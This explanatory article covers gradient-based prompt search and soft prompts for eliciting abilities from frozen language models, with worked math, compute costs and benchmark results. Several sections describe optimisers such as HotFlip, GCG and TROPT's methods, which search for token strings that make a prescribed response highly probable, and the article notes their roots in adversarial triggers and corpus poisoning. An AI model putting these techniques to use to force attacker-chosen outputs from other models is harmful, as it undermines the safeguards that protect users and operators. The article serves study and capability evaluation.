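# Prompts Found by Gradient Search as a Way to Elicit Better Performance from Frozen Language Models

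## Frozen models, prompts and the meaning of elicitation

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word, or for a word missing from the middle. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers set during training. To improve performance on a task, developers usually change the weights, but they can also leave the weights fixed and change the input, as people do when they reword a question to a chatbot. Since about 2020, researchers have automated this rewording by using gradients, the same mathematical tool used to train the model, to search for better inputs. The search often produces a string of words with no apparent meaning, or a set of numerical vectors that don't correspond to any words.

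Prompts found by gradient search have raised scores on many tasks, sometimes by a lot, but it is less clear why. The model may already have had an ability that ordinary wording failed to bring out. Or the search, which usually uses examples with known answers, may have encoded information from those examples in the prompt.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A text of n tokens thus becomes n vectors. The rest of the network computes only with vectors, and it can also process vectors that are not in the table.

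Left-to-right models, such as the GPT series, predict each token from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its predecessors. Masked models predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. The best known of them is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the early work on prompts used. In either design the last layer computes a raw score z(w) for every token w in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

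p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used these probabilities to test which facts models had retained from their training text. The paper introduced LAMA, a benchmark of facts rewritten as sentences with a blank, and checked how highly each model ranked the right token. For "The official language of Mauritius is …", the larger version of BERT gave "English" a log probability of −0.6 (about 55%) and "French" −0.9 (about 41%). "Arabic" came third at −6.2 (about 0.2%).

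Training needs a single number for how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With "English" as the correct answer, the loss on the Mauritius sentence is 0.6; with "Arabic" it would be 6.2. Over a set D of inputs x with correct answers y, the loss is the average

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x).

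Pretraining lowers this loss over a very large body of text and produces a base model. Companies then usually train the base model further to follow instructions or to reason, which makes it a post-trained model. BERT is a base model, while today's chatbots are post-trained. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights. Lester and Constant (2022) point out in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* that an organisation that fine-tunes for many tasks has to store and serve a separate copy of the model for each one. A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, can serve all the tasks at once if something in the input steers it to the right one.

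### Taking the gradient at the input

A gradient is a list of rates: how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in some set changes. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network. In ordinary training the numbers in question are the weights θ, and each step moves them a little against the gradient,

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where η is the step size. But the loss also depends on the input embeddings. If e is the embedding at one position, the backward pass can continue down to e and yield ∂L/∂e, a vector of the same length. For a small shift δ,

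L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + δ · ∂L/∂e,

so a small shift against the gradient lowers the loss while θ stays exactly as it was.

A small step away from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that matches no entry in the vocabulary. Some researchers therefore use the gradient only to help choose which vocabulary token to swap in, so the prompt remains text. Tokens found this way and added to every input of a task are called trigger tokens. Other researchers keep the vectors that the gradient produces, even if they match no token, and the result is called a soft prompt. The term "learned prompt" covers both.

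### One film review, three prompts

Sorting film reviews into positive and negative shows the difference between hand-written prompts and those found by gradient search. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) use the short review "a real joy" as an example. Their hand-written prompt adds "this movie was …" after the review, and they compare the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible" in the blank. Their gradient search found a prompt that no person would write.

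| Kind of prompt | Input for this review | Origin of the added part |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | a real joy. this movie was … | A person's intuition about film reviews |
| Trigger tokens | a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally … | Gradient-guided search over the vocabulary |
| Soft prompt | a real joy. v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ … | Gradient descent on the vectors v₁ to v₅ |

The added part is the same for every review. In the soft prompt, each v is a vector of the same length as an embedding, which is 768 numbers for the base-size BERT, according to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. With five vectors, the search adjusts 3,840 numbers, compared with the model's 110 million weights.

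BERT classified 63.2% of the test reviews correctly with the hand-written prompt and 82.3% with a learned one, using the same weights. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the trigger tokens, because Shin and colleagues' search also picked the words that count as a positive or negative answer, and it could pick several per class where the hand-written prompt had one. In their tests, going from one word per class to three raised BERT's accuracy by about five points, which leaves most of the 19-point gap.

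A hand-written prompt can also contain examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes few-shot prompting as putting several solved examples before the question, all in the same format. Zero-shot prompting includes no examples. Lester and Constant note that limits on input length typically keep text prompts below 50 examples, whereas a soft prompt can condense a dataset of thousands or millions. This capacity makes soft prompts attractive for achieving high scores, but it also makes those scores difficult to interpret.

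### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training. Elicitation matters to the Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it would be in the hands of a skilled user. But "enhance" is too broad for measuring abilities a model already had, because it could include methods that supply the ability.

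*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives a stricter, though admittedly informal, definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does this under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could copy the answers from it.

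*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases its distinction on what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computation, which it calls the model's accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviour inside that set more reliable, and creation enlarges the set. The budget matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast range of token sequences, so knowing only that it could have produced an output is uninformative. The paper is about methods that change the weights, but the same criterion applies to prompts. Some correct answers hardly ever appear when a model answers once, yet turn up when it answers many times and a checker selects the best attempt. Training that makes such answers common can raise a benchmark score sharply without creating a new ability, so a higher score alone doesn't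 distinguish elicitation from creation.

Learned prompts are hard to judge by these standards. If a prompt in ordinary language contains a dictionary, anyone can see that by reading it. Readers can't inspect "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" in this way, and a list of vectors is even harder to inspect, so they have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether such prompts are "reasonable".

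### The lower-bound argument and its weak point

Much of the interest in better prompts rests on a claim that Petroni and colleagues made when they introduced LAMA, that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. They had written one template per type of fact and noticed that other wordings sometimes did better and sometimes worse. "Knew" here means only that the model predicted the right token for the blank. They compared the problem to querying a database for "is-working-for" when it stores employment under "works-for". The query returns nothing, although the fact is there.

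Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, made the argument more fully and gave some evidence for it. Given "DirectX is developed by …", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 35%, and Microsoft, the correct answer, second, with 11%. With "DirectX is created by …", Microsoft narrowly ranked first. With "… released the DirectX", a phrasing mined from Wikipedia, Microsoft led clearly with 17%. Their explanation is that a model may have seen a fact during training in a sentence quite unlike the experimenter's prompt. By selecting and combining better phrasings, they raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA's main set of facts from 31.1% to 39.6%.

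Let K be the share of facts that the model holds, and s(π) the share it gets right with prompt π. If a correct answer can come only from what the model holds, then s(π) ≤ K for every π, and the highest score found so far is the tightest lower bound on K. A low score is only weak evidence that K is low. Shin and colleagues got results close to chance on two datasets that test paraphrase and entailment, but declined to conclude that BERT lacked the relevant knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might elicit it.

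In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) reached the optimistic conclusion that language models know more than researchers had realised. They compared finding out what a model knows to finding out what young children know, which is difficult because children are so sensitive to the form of a question. They observed that with a language model, one can tune the question by gradient descent. Their soft prompts beat earlier methods by wide margins.

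This conclusion depends on the "if" condition being true. The condition is fairly safe to assume for a prompt that a person writes without consulting the answers, although lucky guesses make it less certain. It is less safe for a learned prompt, because the search that produced the prompt had access to correct answers. Jiang and colleagues report that more than half of the answers to LAMA's questions about native languages are French. A prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "French" would get most of these questions right, even if the model held no information about anyone's native language.

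Researchers keep the facts used in the prompt search separate from those in the test. They assume, as Zhong and colleagues put it, that learning where Dante was born should reveal nothing about the birthplace of John Donne. For factual questions, Shin and colleagues also barred proper nouns, and any token that was an answer in the training data, from becoming trigger tokens. Soft prompts can't be filtered this way because their vectors are not words. Lester and Constant approvingly describe a soft prompt as extracting evidence about the task from the labelled dataset. This is useful to an engineer, but it contaminates a measurement of the model's prior knowledge. Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with control experiments, including prompt searches on models with random weights, and found that learned prompts do exploit regularities in the training examples. A score obtained with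 a learned prompt is therefore evidence about the model and the prompt together.

### Where the search came from and what it requires

The technique grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient at the input to estimate which character or word swap would most raise a classifier's loss. This took one backward pass instead of a forward pass for each possible swap. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea to a single token sequence that works on any input from a dataset. Shin and colleagues (2020) instead searched for tokens that make correct answers more probable. By early 2021 several groups were training vectors that didn't have to correspond to tokens in the vocabulary. Li and Liang (2021),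 in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained vectors that the model can attend to as if they were tokens. Qin and Eisner, and Zhong and colleagues, tuned vectors for factual questions. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by training vectors only at the input layer. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) groups these methods under the name "continuous prompts". More recently, *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) analyses a soft prompt of 256 vectors that improves the mathematical performance of a post-trained model with 20 billion parameters.

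All of these searches need gradients, which in practice means access to the model's weights, so a chatbot interface that returns only text is not enough. They usually need labelled data as well. Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts for each type of relation in LAMA, though they also ran their sentiment search with as few as 10 labelled reviews. Computing time varies widely. Shin and colleagues' full sweep over search settings for sentiment took two days on eight graphics processors, while Qin and Eisner could tune a single soft prompt for the larger BERT in a few minutes. Once found, trigger tokens can be typed into an ordinary interface to the same model because they are text, whereas a soft prompt works only where the user can feed vectors directly into the network.

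## How gradient search chooses trigger tokens

Testing every possible string of trigger tokens would take too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows 50,000⁵ strings of five tokens, or about 3 × 10²³. At a thousand strings per second, testing them would take about ten trillion years. Changing one token at a time is more manageable, but a five-token prompt still has about 250,000 neighbours that differ from it in one position. Gradient search therefore uses HotFlip's method of picking out a few promising swaps with a single backward pass. It then tests only those swaps with forward passes, each of which runs the model once from input to output.

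The number of possible strings also limits how much a prompt can store. A prompt chosen from 3 × 10²³ strings can store about 78 bits, which is far too little for the answers to a thousand factual questions. In principle, it is enough for the positive or negative labels of a few dozen reviews, or for a hint about which answer is most common.

### AutoPrompt step by step

AutoPrompt, the method Shin and colleagues used for the film reviews, starts from a template that fixes the places of the input, the trigger tokens and the blank. At first every trigger position holds the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, so the search starts without any wording from a person. It then repeats four steps:

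1. Run a batch of labelled examples through the model with the current prompt. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct labels with respect to the embedding at one trigger position.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding with that gradient, and keep the k tokens with the highest scores. Shin and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 100.
3. Put each of the k candidates into the prompt in turn and run the model on a separate batch of examples. Keep the version that makes the correct labels most probable.
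4. Measure the new prompt on development data, a further set of labelled examples that plays no part in steps 1 to 3.

The search returns the prompt with the best development score across all rounds. Shin and colleagues report its accuracy on a separate test set.

Steps 1 and 2 together take roughly the compute of one forward and one backward pass, because multiplying the gradient by every embedding is about as much work as running the model's output layer. Step 3 adds k forward passes and takes most of the time. Using a fresh batch in step 3 partly protects against tokens that scored well only because of quirks in the first batch.

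The search favours any prompt that makes the correct labels more probable, whatever the reason. Shin and colleagues found that when one label dominated the training data, the prompts often just made that label more likely regardless of the input. They suggest rebalancing the training data, which can reduce the problem.

### Choosing the words that count as answers

A masked model predicts words, so a sentiment test also needs a rule for converting words into classes. AutoPrompt gives each class y a set of label words V(y) and adds up their probabilities in the blank:

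p(y | prompt) = Σ p(w | prompt), with the sum running over the words w in V(y).

Shin and colleagues chose these words automatically, before searching for the trigger tokens. They first trained a logistic classifier, a simple linear model, to predict the class from h, the vector that the language model computes at the blank:

p(y | h) ∝ exp(h · c(y) + b(y)),

where the classifier learns the vector c(y) and the number b(y) for each class. The language model itself scores a word by taking the dot product of h with an output embedding for that word. Output embeddings therefore have the same length as h, and the classifier can process them as if they were h. Shin and colleagues did this for the whole vocabulary and kept the highest-scoring words for each class.

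Some of the chosen words make sense. For RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the positive words included "marvelous" and the negative ones "worse" and "incompetence". Others are odd, such as "partnership" for positive reviews and "unconstitutional" for negative ones. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the method found "nobody" and "nor" for contradiction, but mostly word fragments for the other classes. BERT and RoBERTa were also both most precise on contradiction.

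The label words have a large effect on the score. Going from one word per class to three raised RoBERTa's sentiment accuracy by about ten points, whereas the number of trigger tokens hardly mattered. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, the label words are a second way for information from those examples to affect the result. The method skips choosing label words for factual questions, because the answer is itself a token.

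### The estimate behind the shortlist

Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate, and g the gradient of the log-likelihood ℓ at e. The approximation for small shifts in the previous section, applied to a complete swap, gives

ℓ(e′) − ℓ(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g = e′ · g − e · g.

The term e · g is the same for every candidate, so AutoPrompt can rank candidates by the dot product e′ · g alone.

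Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the same estimate from one-hot vectors, which are 0 everywhere except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's, so the predicted change is the derivative at b minus the derivative at a. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that the two versions agree because looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table, and the multiplication, unlike the lookup, has a derivative. A single backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every token at every position.

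An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the calculation and its weakness. Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Switching to candidate B below changes the embedding by (1, −1), so the predicted change is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.7.

| Candidate | Embedding | Shift from current token | Predicted change in log-likelihood | Actual change |
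|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| B | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | +0.4 |

B has the best estimate, but it makes the prompt worse, and only C improves it. The estimate extends the slope at the current token in a straight line, while the true log-likelihood curves. The next term in the approximation is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the shift and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last column assumes that this term is −1.0 for A and B and +0.6 for C. The term would be negligible for a tiny shift, but tokens sit at fixed distances from one another, so the search can't make the shift arbitrarily small.

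The exact check in step 3 is meant to catch such errors. AutoPrompt would test only B with k = 1, but with k = 2 it would also test C and find the improvement. A larger k makes the search less likely to miss a good token but requires more forward passes.

### Comparing swaps at every position

Searching one position at a time can also waste effort. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the example of a two-token text and a search that picks a position at random each round. If no candidate at the chosen position helps, the next round has an even chance of picking the same position and repeating the same tests. If neither position has a helpful candidate on its shortlist, the search keeps repeating tests without improving the text. The paper also argues that, for a 30-token text, the 150 most promising swaps across all positions are likely to be better than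 the 150 most promising at a single position.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one backward pass to score every token at every position, then shortlists the top k tokens for each position. It creates each candidate prompt by picking a random position and replacing the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist. It then runs the model on all the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

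In a typical run with 20 trigger tokens, GCG shortlists 256 tokens per position at each step, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and tests 512 of them. Over 500 steps, it tests 256,000 prompts. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, timed runs of this size on a model with 12 billion parameters. Their implementation took about an hour on one GPU, while a popular older one took two and a half hours to reach a similar loss. Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, found that GCG was faster than AutoPrompt and gave better results, so they left AutoPrompt out of their published comparisons.

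GCG still changes only one token per step, so it can get stuck at a prompt that any single swap would make worse, even if changing two tokens together would improve it. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompts have evil twins* that the starting point matters a great deal. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 100 documents in response to each of 100 instructions, then used GCG to look for a prompt that made those documents as probable as possible. Starting from arbitrary tokens, GCG did about as well as GPT-4, which read the documents and guessed the instruction. When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, its result beat that guess in 92% of cases and beat the result from arbitrary tokens in 90%. A low score from one run may therefore reflect a bad starting point, which is another reason to treat low scores as weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

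Cardoso and colleagues had similar trouble when they used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Prompts they optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses. Their own method first builds several groups of starting prompts from the model's likely next tokens. It then keeps the groups apart for much of the search so that one early success doesn't displace the rest.

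### Keeping vectors between steps

Another approach is to run ordinary gradient descent on vectors and convert them to tokens by projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. Earlier methods, including FluentPrompt, project after every update. If an update is small, the nearest embedding is still that of the old token, and projection undoes the update.

Wen, Jain and colleagues, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), avoid this with an algorithm called PEZ. It keeps a continuous vector P for each position throughout the search. At each step it projects P to the nearest token P′, runs the model on P′, computes the gradient g there, and applies the update to the continuous vector:

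P ← P − γg,

where γ is the step size. Only the final projection turns the result into a prompt.

Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves the vector by 0.2 from 0 towards 1. A method that projects the vector onto the nearest token after every step returns to 0 each time. PEZ keeps its progress between steps, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1. PEZ is therefore much less sensitive to the step size. When Wen and colleagues searched for text that describes an image, PEZ worked with step sizes from 0.001 to 100, while methods that project every time did little better than random prompts at the smallest step sizes.

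PEZ also takes little compute, since it needs no extra forward passes to test candidates. With a handful of labelled news articles, a search for three tokens took about five minutes. On larger training sets, ten-token prompts gave GPT-2 Large 77.1% accuracy on news topics, against 74.4% and 74.6% for two rival methods. On two sets of reviews, the three methods were about equally accurate. However, Wen and colleagues used a version of AutoPrompt without its candidate tests, which they considered too computationally demanding, so their results don't show that PEZ beats a search that checks its candidates.

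### Keeping a probability distribution over prompts

AutoPrompt and GCG compute a new gradient at every step and throw the old one away. Wang and colleagues' method, Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG), retains some of this information in a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. To draw a token from the distribution π at one position, it computes for every token w

log π(w) − log(−log ε(w)),

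where ε(w) is a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the token with the highest total. This procedure, the Gumbel-Max trick, selects each token with exactly the probability π(w). Once the random numbers are fixed, the distributions determine one specific prompt. The search can then lower the loss of that prompt, whereas an earlier method called GBDA lowers the average loss over all the prompts that its distributions might produce.

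Choosing the token with the highest total has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which token has the highest total. SGCG therefore uses the chosen token when it runs the model, but computes the gradient as if the totals had gone into the model directly. This is another approximation, so SGCG tests each change. At each step it picks a position, adjusts the distribution there, draws new random numbers and runs the model on the resulting prompt. It keeps the change only if the loss is the lowest among its recent attempts.

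Wang and colleagues tested SGCG and GCG on six classification datasets with two small models, using 16 labelled examples per class for the search. SGCG was more accurate in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but its average lead was about half a percentage point. Its largest gain was on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, where GPT-2 Large's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.8%. On that dataset, GCG found almost no further improvements after about 400 steps.

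Checking each change mattered more than this difference. Without the check, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews and from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon reviews, but rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on IMDB, another set of film reviews. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to overfitting, meaning that the search with the check had fitted its prompt too closely to the training reviews. Prompts of 5 tokens also did better on IMDB than prompts of 20, the reverse of the usual pattern. Overfitting is plausible because the search used only 32 reviews, each with a yes-or-no label, and 20 tokens can in principle hold about 300 bits. With so few examples, a better optimiser can fit the prompt more closely to them without bringing out more of the model's ability.

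### What each method fixes, and at what cost

The table compares the work required at each step. The model repeats this work for every example in the batch. For HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues' original method, the table uses the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, which makes the highest-scoring swap without checking it.

| Method | Kept between steps | Work per step | Main improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
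| HotFlip | One prompt | One forward and one backward pass | Avoids testing every swap |
| AutoPrompt | One prompt | The same, plus k forward passes | Checks the estimate before accepting a token |
| GCG | One prompt | The same, plus typically 512 forward passes | Compares swaps at all positions |
| PEZ | A vector per position | One forward and one backward pass | Lets small updates add up |
| SGCG | A distribution per position | The same, plus one forward pass | Reuses past gradients and checks each change |

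Many more variants exist, and most papers test their own under different conditions. TROPT, a software library that Ben-Tov and Sharif released in June 2026, provides 17 optimisers through one interface. Some use gradients to choose token swaps, some optimise continuous vectors or distributions, and some use no gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 of them on four models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They gave each optimiser the same amount of computation to find 20 tokens that made a prescribed response as probable as possible.

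PAL, a variant of GCG that tests 128 candidates per step and makes other small changes to how it samples them, had the best average rank, about 3 out of 14. MAC, which adds a running average of past gradients to GCG, came next at about 3.5, and GCG was at about 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, but MAC's was not. MAC's result suggests that using past gradients helps a little at most, as does the half-point advantage of SGCG, which was not in this comparison. PEZ and GBDA ranked near the bottom, and HotFlip was significantly worse than every other method.

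The comparison also included RAL, a version of PAL that tests random swaps by replacing the gradient with random numbers. RAL ranked about 5, level with GCG. PAL was clearly ahead of RAL, so gradients still helped, but testing candidates exactly seems to contribute more than choosing them well. A search for trigger tokens can therefore do without gradients if it can still measure the loss, for example through an interface that returns the probabilities of a given text.

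These rankings may not fully apply to the searches used for elicitation. Each run in the main comparison used a single instruction, so a low loss does not show whether the tokens would help with new inputs. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on a search-engine task with embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. The optimisers ranked in nearly the same order, and those with the lowest loss also did best on queries that the search had not used. Neither task resembles learning a prompt from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues' results on small models are more direct evidence for that case.

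Every method here must produce a prompt made of tokens from the vocabulary, and that restriction appears to lower performance more than the choice of optimiser does. In Wen and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 Large, the three token-based methods scored within three points of one another on news topics, and the best scored 77.1%. A soft prompt, which doesn't have to be converted to text, scored 92.8%.

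## How soft prompts are trained

A soft prompt doesn't have to match the vocabulary, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it directly. Let S be a sequence of L vectors, each of length d, the length of the model's token embeddings. If E(x) stands for the embeddings of an input x, the model receives

[S; E(x)],

which means S followed by E(x). With a ten-vector prompt, a 30-token film review reaches the model as 40 vectors. Training looks for the S that makes the correct outputs in a set of examples D most probable:

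S* = argmin over S of −(1/|D|) Σ Σ log p_θ(y_t | [S; E(x)], y_<t).

The first sum runs over the examples (x, y) in D. The second runs over the tokens y_t of the correct output, and y_<t stands for the output tokens before y_t. The formula is the usual cross-entropy loss, except that the weights θ are constants and S is the only variable. Lester and colleagues call the method prompt tuning.

### One training step

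The experimenter first chooses L and gives S some starting values. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples, look up their embeddings and put the same S in front of each.
2. Run the frozen model and compute the loss on the correct outputs.
3. Backpropagate the loss to S, which gives one rate of change for each of its L × d numbers.
4. Move S a little against this gradient and leave θ as it was.

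The loss in part 2 covers only the output. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts that make models rate chatbot replies as human annotators do. They masked the prompt and the input text out of the loss, so that only better predictions of the rating could lower it.

In part 3 the gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer, because S is at the network's input and the loss is computed at its output. Prompt tuning therefore saves more memory than time. Fine-tuning stores a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight, while prompt tuning stores them only for S. Even the related method of prefix tuning saved only a modest amount of time. In Li and Liang's experiments, one pass over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and 0.3 hours with fine-tuning.

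### Why vectors are easier to search than tokens

Token searches have to test candidates because the gradient's estimate is unreliable when one token replaces another. Soft prompt training can move each vector in steps small enough to make the estimate as accurate as necessary. It can also move all L vectors at once, whereas GCG changes one token per step. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to alternatives to full fine-tuning that need fewer resources, describes soft prompts as converting a discrete optimisation problem into a continuous one.

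The continuous space also contains every token prompt, because the embeddings of any L tokens are themselves a possible S. If t stands for a string of L trigger tokens, then

min over S of Loss(S) ≤ min over t of Loss(E(t)).

Li and Liang use this argument to rank soft prompts above token prompts in expressive power. But the inequality compares the best possible prompts of each kind, and gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt. It also applies only to training loss, and a prompt that fits the training examples better may do worse on new inputs.

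### How much a soft prompt can hold

A soft prompt of ten vectors, each of dimension 4,096, contains 40,960 numbers, about 0.0006% as many as a model with 7 billion parameters. It can still store far more than a text prompt of the same length. At 16 bits per number, the ten vectors take up about 655,000 bits, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can store only about 156 bits.

Trigger tokens are too short to store the answers to a thousand factual questions, but we can't assume the same of soft prompts. The 256-vector prompt in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* has 737,280 numbers, though training won't necessarily use all of that capacity. The paper cautions that the number of vectors doesn't measure how much information a prompt contains, since each vector holds many continuous values.

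### Vectors at the input or at every layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information between positions by attention. At each layer, every position has a key vector and a value vector. Another position compares its query vector with the keys and takes in an average of the values, giving more weight to values whose keys match best. A soft prompt affects the answer because later positions attend to it in this way.

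In prompt tuning, the frozen model computes the prompt's keys and values from S, layer by layer. Li and Liang's prefix tuning instead trains the keys and values directly at every layer. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) adapted this approach to classification and to labelling tasks such as finding names in a text. The table compares the sizes for a model with 32 layers and full-length keys and values.

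| Method | What the search adjusts | Numbers for ten positions | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Input vectors | 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 | 0.0006% |
| Prefix tuning, P-tuning v2 | A key and a value at every layer | 10 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 2,621,440 | 0.04% |

Training vectors at every layer helped a great deal in Li and Liang's tests. They trained GPT-2 to describe restaurants from tables of data and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with text written by people. Prefix tuning scored 69.7. Training only input vectors scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty, so a longer prompt didn't close the gap. Vectors near the output affect the prediction more directly. When Liu and colleagues added vectors to only some of BERT's 24 layers, the later layers always worked better. On one entailment test, adding vectors to just the last eight layers worked almost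 as well as adding them to all 24.

These gains make the results harder to interpret as elicitation. In a left-to-right model with the prompt at the start, the keys and values at the prompt's positions depend only on S. Every soft prompt is therefore equivalent to some prefix, but prefix tuning can also give layer 20 a key and a value that the layers below would never produce from any input. A high score then shows what the upper layers can do when someone writes directly into the model's internal state, which may be more than any input could achieve. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) trains only input vectors for this reason.

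P-tuning v2 also replaces the model's word predictions with a new output layer, which starts from random values and learns from the labelled examples. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on four tasks, the new layer improved scores by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The layer is still a trained component outside the frozen model, so evaluators who want to measure the model's existing abilities have good reason to leave it out.

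### Choices that affect the result

Researchers use very different settings, as four examples show.

| Work | Frozen model | Vectors | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues | T5, up to 11 billion parameters | 100 | 0.3 | 30,000 steps of 32 examples |
| Janusko and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 0.8 to 9 billion | 32 | 0.03 | 3 passes over 9,615 examples |
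| *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation* | Qwen3, 4 billion | 256 | 0.03, falling to 0.003 | 200 steps of 64 examples |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 1 to 3 | 0.005 at most | Up to 5 passes over ten images |

The last row refers to *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trains a model that processes images and text to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs.

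Learning rates for soft prompts are usually high. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompts but 0.001 to fine-tune the same models, and Lester and Constant report that the large value was important. This is probably because common optimisers rescale the gradient so that each trained number moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over 200 steps, a rate of 0.001 can move a number by about 0.2, and a rate of 0.03 by about 6. Fine-tuning can combine tiny changes in billions of weights, but a prompt has few numbers, so each may have to move further.

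Researchers agree less on starting values. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers, embeddings of common words and embeddings of the task's class labels. Class labels worked best, though the differences vanished in the largest model. With little training data, Li and Liang got poor and erratic results from random values, and better results even from irrelevant words such as "elephant". Janusko and colleagues found that starting from a written instruction generally worked better than random values for Llama models, but slightly worse for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. *Your Model Already Knows* starts from the embedding of a single space, on the grounds that a meaningful phrase changes the model's behaviour at once and training may first have to undo the damage. The space did best on five of eight datasets. Starting from class labels makes elicitation harder to measure, because it puts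 the permitted answers into the prompt before training begins. Part of any gain may then come from information that a person could have written down.

Longer prompts help up to a point. Lester and colleagues saw only marginal gains beyond 20 vectors. Liu and colleagues got their best results with fewer than 20 vectors on simple classification and about 100 on harder labelling tasks. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation* trained prompts to reproduce the solutions of a version of the same model that had received extra training in mathematics by reinforcement learning. Two vectors recovered 51% of that version's lead on test questions, 32 recovered 90%, 256 recovered 93% and 512 recovered 88%. With very long prefixes, Li and Liang also saw test performance get slightly worse while training loss kept falling, which suggests overfitting.

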